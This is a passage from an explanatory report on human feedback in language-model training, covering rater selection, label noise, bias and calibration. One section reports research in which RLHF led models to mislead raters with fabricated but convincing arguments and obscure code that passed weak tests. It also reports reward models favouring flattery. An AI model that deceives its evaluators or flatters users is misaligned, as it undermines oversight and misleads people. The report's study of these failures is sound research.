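The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a model of the same size, wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

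Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters, while the correlation for true correctness was only 0.49.

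The raters were better qualified than typical crowdworkers. For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. A trial round had narrowed the two groups from 45 and 20 people. Raters had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

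| | Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

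The models' own accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters' accuracy on programs fell from 68.7% to 54.3%. In the first column, raters ended up wrong more often than chance. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later errors weren't simply left over from harder problems.

Raters put at least as much effort into the later outputs, so laziness doesn't explain the decline. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the question raters made more errors on the later outputs, so a few gullible people didn't cause the decline either.

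Training had changed the outputs so that the raters' usual checks no longer worked. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. The programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters ran tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure let raters find the mistake.

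To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers on QuALITY and only programs that passed every test on APPS. Correctness improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards. The programming comparison is more informative because the researchers mainly changed how many tests a program had to pass. On QuALITY, the new reward did not depend on the argument given for an answer, so it removed the incentive to persuade as well as the incentive to be wrong. Raters often found the resulting explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

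Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so their experiment can't show how much better experts would have done.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering half of the original study. The software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage during training. Because the generator usually couldn't know the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could reward little besides persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

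They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models, a newer generator (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. The generator's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the newer generator and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original decline. They didn't test which of their other changes prevented the decline. They reran only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human study.

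Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique titled *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Withholding the passage is a fair way to model a rater who can't see the error at all. But in the original paper they said they were studying standard training, and few companies would knowingly train a model to answer questions about stories it couldn't read.

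The question-answering results therefore show what can happen when the reward carries almost no information about correctness, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads raters. The programming result is stronger evidence, although Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They still wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect.

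### Length, confidence and flattery

When raters can't judge quality directly, length is an easy substitute. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of pairs and the shorter in 40%. A reward model trained on such pairs correctly predicted the raters' choice 80% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 59% when they had chosen the shorter.

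Longer answers are sometimes better, so the 58% isn't an error rate, but the difference in accuracy suggests that the reward model relied on length more than the raters did. Zhao and colleagues trained another version whose scores depended less on length, and it reached 71% and 67%. Its overall agreement with raters fell from 70.8% to 69.0%, so a company that ranked reward models by agreement with the same raters would have kept the more biased one.

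Confidence may have a similar effect. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident answer with a small mistake over a correct but heavily qualified one, because the confident answer seems more complete. The paper reports no new measurements. The size of the effect probably depends on whether the rater can spot the mistake.

Researchers have better evidence on flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in Anthropic's data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

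Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above truth. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a generator write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers, which optimises more strongly for the reward, made the selected answer agree with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest.

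They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Users who give feedback on a product are in this position. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but say this is different from training on hired raters' judgements. An independent rater may know that the user is wrong.

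### How much random noise training tolerates

Training can cope with a surprising amount of carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who sometimes stops reading and tosses a coin. Coin tosses pull the choice shares towards 50% but can't push them past it, so the better answer keeps its lead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a slightly different model, in which chance reverses a share η of the labels. If a share p of careful raters would choose the better answer, the noisy share is

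(1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p).

When p is 90%, the better answer's lead is 2.20. Reversing 20% of the labels reduces it to 1.05, and reversing 40% reduces it to 0.32. The lead disappears only at 50%. Wang and colleagues estimate the noise in real preference datasets at 20% to 40%, which would be tolerable if it were all random.

Random noise did very little harm in some experiments. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that corrects for reversed labels did better with about 27% of the labels deliberately reversed than ordinary DPO did without the added noise. But in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the accuracy of ordinary DPO dropped quickly as the share of reversed labels grew. In that test, some pairs were more likely to be reversed than others.

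Researchers have studied the limits more closely in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a wrong answer key is analogous to a rater's error. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting up to 30% of the answer keys changed little in most settings. At 50%, a Llama model trained on mathematics and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles did clearly worse.

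Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answers in training data do more harm than earlier researchers had reported. Those researchers had found that models trained entirely on wrong answers did almost as well as models trained on right ones, but when Zhu and Kang rechecked the data, at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. With these removed, training on wrong answers gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on right ones. A half-and-half mixture lowered accuracy by about 3%, and algorithms designed to resist noise didn't recover what was lost.

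Zhu and Kang's most relevant test used real human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They found errors in 372 of the 600 examples they checked. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. People make more mistakes on some questions than on others, so their errors aren't spread randomly across the dataset.

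Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a formula that helps to reconcile these results. They define J as the probability that the checker approves a right answer minus the probability that it approves a wrong one. In their model of training, the share p of wrong answers to a given prompt changes at the rate

−η × (J / s) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is now the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows the process. If J is negative, they take over. An experiment with a small model writing Python programs showed the same switch at J = 0.

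J can be positive on average but negative on some prompts. A checker that approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has an average J of 0.5. But on questions where it approves 70% of polished wrong answers and only 60% of plain right ones, J is −0.1, and training makes the wrong answers more common. A wrong answer key also makes J negative on its question, which probably explains why Zhu and Kang found lasting damage where the formula for random noise predicts only a delay.

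### When cleaning the data backfires

Much of the noise in preference data is obvious on a second look. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared Anthropic's labels with the rankings of eight strong reward models. For about a quarter of the pairs, at most three of the eight rankings matched the label, and for 7% none did. In one pair where none matched, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and some toys. Yeh and colleagues had people reread a sample of the pairs where none matched. Of the cases where these people also disagreed with the label, 64% were plain mislabelling.

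*RLTHF* (2025) describes correcting such slips by reversing the 20% to 25% of labels in two public datasets that a reward model contradicted. DPO on the relabeled data then produced better models. But this method relies on the reward model being right more often than the labels it overrules. When naive raters share an error, the reward model learns it too. If experts supply a fifth of the labels on the polished wrong answer, the reward model still scores that answer higher, and the method reverses the experts' correct labels.

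Statistical corrections carry the same risk. Wang and colleagues show how to estimate the lead that raters' choices would have given an answer without random noise. If 80% of raters prefer the wrong answer and the assumed noise rate is 10%, their formula raises the wrong answer's lead from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to ln 7 ≈ 1.95. Their training method also gives little weight to any label that strongly contradicts the reward model's current scores. This protects the model from careless labels, but it also reduces the influence of a minority of raters who have noticed something the others missed. ITU-R avoids that problem in listening tests by forbidding organisers to drop listeners for disagreeing with the panel.

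### When cheap labels are enough

Several cheap labels can replace one expert label if each non-expert rater is right more than half the time and the raters' mistakes are independent. The less accurate the raters are, the more of them are needed. To match an expert who is right 90% of the time, a majority vote needs about five raters who are right 75% of the time, or about 40 who are right 60% of the time. If an expert label costs ten times as much as a non-expert one, using the 75% raters is cheaper than using the expert, but using the 60% raters is more expensive.

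A company does not need to collect all those votes on the same pair. A reward model learns from features that many pairs share, so single labels on 40 similar pairs can train it about as well as 40 labels on one pair, and they also cover more prompts. This favours cheap labels for qualities that most people can judge, such as whether an answer addresses the question.

If raters choose the polished wrong answer 80% of the time, collecting more labels from them will not correct the error. The same raters may be right 75% of the time on ordinary pairs, and their overall average would hide the difference. A company that wants to replace expert labels with cheaper ones therefore has to measure its raters' accuracy separately for each kind of error in the answers.

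## Choosing raters

Before choosing raters, a company has to decide how it will use their judgements. A preference for a simple answer over a technical one is good evidence of what customers like but poor evidence of which answer is correct. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles that raters can play and finds each in published research, though designers seldom explain which one they intend.

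### What a rater is for

In the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every output. A label is right if the designers would have chosen it, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

In the evidence model, raters supply information that the designers lack. This information may be factual, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive.

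Coyne compares raters in the authority model to a small legislature. Their choices bind the company because of who they are, even when no independent standard makes one choice correct. The raters need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company must have agreed to accept their decisions.

| What raters provide | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their labels |
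|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | People likely to agree with the designers | Designers' own labels, or agreement between raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Agreement between raters | Usually a majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share of raters choosing each output |
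| A decision | A random, representative sample | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne accepts agreement between raters as a check on factual judgements. But raters can make the same mistake, so comparing their judgements with a known right answer is a better check where one exists.

Whether general readers are wrong to prefer AI prose depends on their role as raters. In the imitation experiment, they slightly preferred the prompted AI passages, while trained writers mostly chose the human ones. If raters stand in for a model's designers, the general readers are wrong only if the designers would have chosen the human passages. A company can then overrule the general readers if its designers hate clichés, or the trained writers if its designers like easy prose.

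If raters' preferences are treated as evidence, the best choice of raters depends on the question. General readers are poor judges of how many stock phrases a passage contains. They are much better judges of what the public enjoys, a question on which writers are unrepresentative. If raters are instead given the authority to decide what is good, their preferences can't be mistaken, but college-educated readers recruited online have a weak claim to that authority because they are not a representative sample.

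Coyne leaves questions of style mainly to a model's designers, because a company has a reputational interest in how its model talks. Questions of factual accuracy require evidence, and deciding whether a model should take a side in a political controversy requires authority. On this view, the company would settle the dispute over AI prose, perhaps with evidence about its customers.

Mixing the roles can ruin the data. If a company recruits a varied public to learn what people find offensive, then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff, the data will reflect only the staff's opinions. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request for company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. Coyne also warns that a company can attribute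 decisions it still controls to experts or the public, and so shift the blame for any harm.

Coyne's remedy is to split the judgement into separate qualities and give each its own raters and instructions. Somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of who should decide.

### Lay raters are the users

The best argument for lay raters is that they resemble the people who will use the model. A parent who wants a bedtime story gains little from a model trained to avoid phrases that novelists find too familiar. A company needs a good reason to train its model to please a small profession if doing so makes the model worse for its customers.

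One reason is that users are also affected by faults they can't see. Someone might choose a program because it is tidy, without knowing that it has a security hole that an attacker can use to steal their data. Their customers, who had no say in the choice, may lose data too.

This reply is strong only for faults that do harm when nobody notices them, such as a security hole, a wrong dose or a mistranslated clause in a contract. Pre-echo doesn't harm a listener who never hears it, though people can learn to hear it. Clichés are probably similar, since a reader may enjoy a stock phrase once but tire of it after meeting it in every story the model writes. A single comparison can't show this, but a company could test for it by having lay raters read fifty of the model's stories and then asking for their preferences again.

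Lay raters can judge well whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read, but experts should judge the faults that harm readers who don't notice them. The company then has to find people who can detect those faults.

### Credentials

Degrees and job titles are easy to check, and the preference dataset MultiPref relied on them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset had 227 raters and that each pair went to two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field.

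*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared graduates' and crowdworkers' verdicts on the 2,885 pairs where the two graduates agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one group called a tie, and they chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which each group agrees internally tend to be easy. Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for handling split votes.

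Credentials therefore affect the labels, but the comparison can't show that the graduates were right. They disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, so a relevant degree did not give them a common standard. The comparison also didn't test whether they could detect particular faults.

The choice of rater group did not change the ranking of the six models in the dataset. Jha attributes this partly to luck and to the small number of models, and estimates an 86% probability that switching groups would move at least one model in a ranking of ten. Even if the ranking stays the same, the choice of group could affect a reward model, which learns from the individual labels.

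A short test is better evidence of expertise than a degree. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, determined raters' eligibility by their answers to ten questions about the background knowledge each paper required, regardless of who they were. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used tests closer to the rating task. Undergraduates had to separate sound science questions from ones with factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty, and one of the seven failed. Crowd raters had to confirm or reject the type of risk assigned to a tutoring conversation, and 24 of 33 passed.

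Each *SafeTutors* test had ten items and a pass mark of about eight, which keeps out most guessers but is less effective at separating mediocre raters from strong ones. A rater with a 70% chance of answering each item correctly would pass 38% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would fail 7% of the time.

### Agreement with the developers or with other raters

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters very differently. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. They compared candidates' labels with their own and generally rejected those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They picked people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter by agreement, although they banned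 a few people who did very poor work.

Testing candidates against the developers' labels makes sense if raters are meant to extend the developers' judgement, but it also passes on the developers' blind spots. If the developers overlook a security hole and label the insecure program as better, a candidate who spots the hole loses a mark. Developers and outside experts sometimes disagree. In MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, Jha found 246 cases where the benchmark's creators all agreed with each other and the experts they had recruited all agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of these cases.

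Agreement with other raters is a weaker test, since the other raters may know no more than the candidate. ITU-R forbids organisers to exclude listeners on this ground, but people who collect text labels do it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hostile comments about immigrants on German TikTok, dropped a rater who had passed the attention checks but whose answers to one question rarely matched the others' (an average kappa of 0.13). That rater may have misunderstood the question or read the comments differently from everyone else.

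The same preference for agreement can also lead researchers to discard individual labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 pairs of outputs collected for the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers kept the three scores closest to one another. Suppose the second output is a tidy program with a security hole. Three raters miss the hole and give 2, 2 and 1, while two notice it and give −3 and −2. All five scores average 0, a tie, and the researchers left ties out of reward-model training. After filtering, only 2, 2 and 1 remain. Their average rounds to 2, so the insecure program is labeled as the better output.

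Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they credit to their recruitment, quality control and filtering. They calculated the kappa after discarding the scores that disagreed most, so it is a poor measure of how much the original raters agreed.

### Performance on a golden set

A golden set is a collection of items that experts have already labelled. Candidates label the same items, and the company admits those whose labels match the experts' closely enough.

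Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, chose raters for speech, music and sound effects by comparing candidates' scores with experts' scores. Raters scored each clip from 1 to 10 on four qualities. Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity and fidelity, and production complexity measures how many components the sound has. Enjoyment and usefulness depend more on taste. The researchers admitted only candidates whose scores for production quality and complexity correlated above 0.7 with the experts'. They recruited 158 raters and collected ratings for about 97,000 clips.

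Tjandra and colleagues did not test candidates on enjoyment or usefulness, because they wanted a range of opinions on both. In Coyne's terms, they wanted evidence about people's views on these two qualities and evidence about facts on the other two. But the same raters scored all four, and people who pass a test of technical listening may enjoy different things from people who fail it. In AudioEval, for example, music graduates enjoyed the clips less than lay raters did. Tjandra and colleagues say their raters represented the general public, but Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* that these raters had audio-related backgrounds. If they did, the enjoyment scores are weaker evidence of public taste.

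A correlation of 0.7 is also easier to reach than it looks if the golden set contains both terrible and excellent recordings. Suppose experts give half the clips scores around 3 and the other half scores around 8, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A candidate who can tell the two halves apart but hears no differences within them gives scores with the same averages and the same spread, at random within each half. The correlation is then

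2.5² / (2.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.86,

so the candidate passes easily. A company that needs raters to compare good recordings should calculate the correlation on good recordings alone.

### What recent datasets report

Companies publish little about how they choose raters for their current models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. For HelpSteer3, contractors recruited over 6,400 raters, who needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, which suggests that they found them worth the money.

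Many of the tests that researchers describe measure attention. In Community Alignment, a large multinational preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of training tasks were attention tests. In one, the prompt was a request for an essay for a school science project, and only one response was an essay. The others were a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes checks in which researchers reversed the word order of sentences or deleted up to a third of the characters. Raters got over 97% of these right. Such checks catch raters who aren't reading, but a rater who passes could still miss a wrong step in a proof.

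### Building control pairs

A control pair plays the same role as the hidden reference in a listening test. To build one, an expert copies a correct output and introduces one fault into the copy. For example, the expert could change a program that handles a user's text safely so that it pastes the text straight into a database query. The two versions should match in length, comments and layout, so that a rater can't find the right answer by choosing the neater one. Experts can also find a fault in a real output and correct it, which is slower but produces a more realistic pair.

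The company then tests the pair on people who don't know where the fault is. Other experts should nearly always choose the version without the fault, and naive raters should do no better than chance. ITU-R sets a similar requirement for the anchors in tests of nearly perfect codecs. If naive raters also choose correctly, the pair is useful only as an attention check. If experts miss the fault, it may be too subtle or may not be a fault at all.

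Testing raters on pairs with planted flaws could become circular if experts are defined as the people who pass the test and good pairs as the ones that experts pass. An attack on the program can prove that a security hole planted in code is real, but no outside test can prove that a cliché planted in a story makes it worse.

Next, the company mixes the pairs into ordinary work without telling the raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such items need an answer that is certain and the same format as everything else, so that raters treat them the same way. They tested this with 90 raters on Prolific. Some of the hidden checks were ordinary preference pairs with clear answers, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking pairs were better at identifying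 raters who did well on the rest of the task.

Liu and colleagues chose their ordinary-looking pairs by taking those that a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. This is a low-effort way to find easy pairs and catch careless raters, but it is a bad way to find errors that only experts would notice, because a reward model trained on naive raters' labels can be wrong about those even when its certainty is high. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could check the selection. This would remove pairs with wrong answers but would not add hard pairs.

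The company should score each rater separately for each kind of fault, since someone who spots logical errors may know nothing about database security. If a rater must get 15 of 20 control pairs right to pass the test for one kind of fault, a guesser has a 2% chance of passing, a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance. Testing four kinds of fault takes 80 control pairs per rater. If these make up 5% of the work, the rater must judge 1,600 pairs to complete the test, so a company that hires people for short jobs will have to test them before they start.

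Easy pairs should not count towards this score. If the company adds 30 pairs with obvious faults to the 20 subtle ones, a rater who guesses on the subtle pairs can expect about 40 right answers out of 50. That 80% looks respectable but doesn't show whether the rater can spot the faults that matter. The company can use the easy pairs as a separate attention check.

A rater may notice the fault and still choose the faulty output, so the company should ask for a one-sentence reason for each choice. HelpSteer3's raters wrote one for every pair. A reason that mentions the database query shows that the rater saw the problem, whichever program they chose.

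### Where control pairs fail

Raters can learn which items are tests by discussing them online or by seeing the same ones repeatedly. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred of these test items, called golden questions, partly because a small set is easier to game. The company also needs to retire old golden questions. If raters suddenly do much better on old ones than on new ones of the same difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

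Planted faults may not resemble the ones a model makes. An expert who plants errors in proofs may favour sign errors, while the model typically cites a theorem that doesn't quite apply. A rater can then score well and still miss most of the real errors. The company can reduce this problem by including faults that experts found in the model's recent outputs, but it has to keep adding new ones as the model changes. Experts still can't plant faults they haven't thought of, such as the whistle that 60 listeners missed in Swedish Radio's tests.

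*Diverging Preferences* found that many pairs have no agreed answer, often because raters want different lengths or formats. If researchers screen raters with a control pair whose "correct" answer depends on one of these tastes, they will remove people for having a different one.

For matters of taste, a company can still check whether raters repeat their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and 20 or more other items before each repeat. They warn that repeats can't identify raters who consistently interpret the task differently. Huang and colleagues describe MusicEval, a dataset of generated music rated by 14 professional musicians and advanced students. Its organisers repeated some clips and also slipped in music made by people. The human-made clips resemble hidden references, except that a human piece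 isn't always better than a generated one.

### Paying for right answers

A company can pay raters more when they do well on the checks. Liu and colleagues analyse such payments in *How Humans Help LLMs*, by largely the same team as the golden-question study. In their coin-toss model of carelessness, a rater reads a share η of the pairs carefully. Careful reading takes effort, and the company can't observe η. It sees only how many of n checked items the rater passes. The chance of passing one is

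(1 + cη) / 2,

where c measures how informative the check is. If an expert does the checking, c depends on how clear the better output is. It is 0.81 if the expert and a careful rater would each choose the same output 95% of the time, but only 0.19 if each would choose it 72% of the time.

The amount that each check reveals about the rater's effort, called the Fisher information, is

I = c² / (1 − c²η²).

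If a rater reads 90% of the pairs carefully, an expert learns roughly as much from checking one clear pair as from checking 36 ambiguous ones. On three real preference datasets, where many pairs were ambiguous, Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 items per rater to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, experts would have to check 10% to 50% of the pairs, so it may make as much sense to have them do the labelling.

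Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of paying. Under a bonus scheme, the rater gets a fixed sum for passing at least a set number of checks. Under linear pay, every passed check adds the same amount. They calculate how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly. As n grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(I × n × log n) for a bonus, and 1 / (I × n) for linear pay.

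Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 divides the loss by about 2.3 under a bonus and by 4 under linear pay. The loss falls less under a bonus because more checks let raters predict more accurately how much care will earn it, so they can ease off until they have only a small margin for error. Some risk of an unlucky failure remains, and raters who dislike risk want compensation for it. Raters can always be slightly less careful; if they could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, a bonus would work almost perfectly with enough checks.

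The theory assumes that bad labels come from a lack of effort, but higher pay won't help a rater spot a security hole they don't know how to recognize. Tying pay to performance on subtle control pairs may still help select capable raters, because people who expect to fail have a reason to take other work. But it will also underpay honest raters if the company sends them pairs they aren't equipped to judge.

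The choice of check matters even more when raters' pay depends on the result. Liu and colleagues favour repeated pairs over expert checks because repeated pairs are cheaper and don't penalise unusual tastes. But a rater who always chooses the longer answer would be consistent on repeated pairs, and so would earn the full payment without reading either answer.

### Dividing the work

Human preference data is expensive even without specialist raters. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. He says buyers discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

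Hidden checks add relatively little to the cost of labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items in a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Control pairs at the same rate would also add $250, plus the cost of paying experts to make them and try them out, although one set can test many raters.

Sending only some pairs to experts saves more money. Suppose an expert label costs $10 and a naive label $1, and a fifth of 10,000 pairs need an expert. Having experts label every pair would cost $100,000, while sending them only the pairs that need an expert, and the rest to naive raters, would cost $28,000. If a tenth of the pairs that need an expert are missed, naive raters will label those 200 pairs, and the labels may be systematically wrong.

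HelpSteer3 divides pairs by subject, and specialist groups judged the 54% that covered science and mathematics, code, and languages other than English. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% and 73.7% on the RM-Bench and JudgeBench tests, about ten points above the best earlier results. Wang and colleagues did not have ordinary raters label the same pairs, so the specialists may account for only part of the improvement. Subject labels can also be too broad. A software engineer may know little about security, and a prompt in the general category may include a question about medicine.

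*Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, uses a crowd to judge some criteria and expert panels to judge those that need specialised knowledge. For an answer about medicines, a pharmacist could check the dose while a lay rater judges whether the instructions are clear. This division also fits Coyne's advice to collect separate judgements for separate qualities.

For some qualities, a company may no longer need non-expert raters. Summarizing other people's work, Gehrmann (2025) writes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and automatic quality measures already outperform these raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality human labels can improve them further. Gehrmann's own experiments compare programs with one another, and they suggest that programs, like raters, need to be matched to the task. CometKiwi, a small translation measure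 from 2022, predicted which of two English-to-Chinese translations people had rated higher 86% of the time on hard examples, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, the figures were 59% for CometKiwi and 77% for GPT-4o.

A program can outperform naive raters only where there is a standard to measure both against. It can't be a better authority than the public on what the public likes. It may also have picked up naive raters' habits. When Jha had three open-weight language models judge MultiPref pairs, all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the graduates, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests, but did not test, that the models learned this tendency from crowdsourced preference data.

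A company can use control pairs to test its reward model as well as its raters. If the model detects a kind of fault that naive raters miss, paying naive raters to look for it wastes money. If the model misses it too, the company needs labels from raters who have shown that they can see it.

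## Calibrating raters

Raters who notice the same fault can still record it differently. One might give the output 80 out of 100 and another 50, or the same rater might penalize the fault on Monday but not on Friday. Calibration means making ratings consistent across raters and over time. It changes how raters record the faults they notice, so it can't help with faults they miss. Training can do more because it can also teach raters to notice faults.

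### Training listeners

For the most sensitive BS.1116 tests, ITU-R has listeners practise on everything they will later grade, preferably in groups of about three so they can discuss the faults they detect. ITU-R says this training can turn some people "with initially low ability into experts for the purposes of the test".

*Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes training of this kind. The Open Dataset of Audio Quality (ODAQ) began with MUSHRA grades from 26 experienced listeners, who had worked in audio for nearly 13 years on average. The researchers added grades from 16 undergraduates in telecommunications and music production who had no experience of MUSHRA tests.

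Most of the test recordings isolate one fault. Engineers set a codec badly so that it produces only pre-echo, for example, or only "spectral holes", where parts of the frequency range drop out. The students met in groups of up to four, three times in two weeks. They heard obvious faults first, then compared uncompressed audio with codecs of medium and high quality, and finally studied the specific faults in the test and discussed how to listen for them. Each student then practised alone with the test software.

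The students gave slightly higher grades than the experienced listeners, but they distinguished the quality levels and gave consistent results. The test can't show how much of this skill came from the training, because no untrained students took it and some of the trained students already had musical ear training from their degree.

The researchers also told eight of the students that two of the filtered training recordings were MUSHRA's "anchors", while the other eight heard the same recordings without that label. In the test, the students who knew the term graded these recordings over 10 points lower when they served as anchors alongside recordings with other kinds of fault than when they appeared among other filtered recordings. These students tended to put the anchors at the bottom of the scale and everything else above them. The other students and the experienced listeners mostly gave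 the recordings similar grades in both settings.

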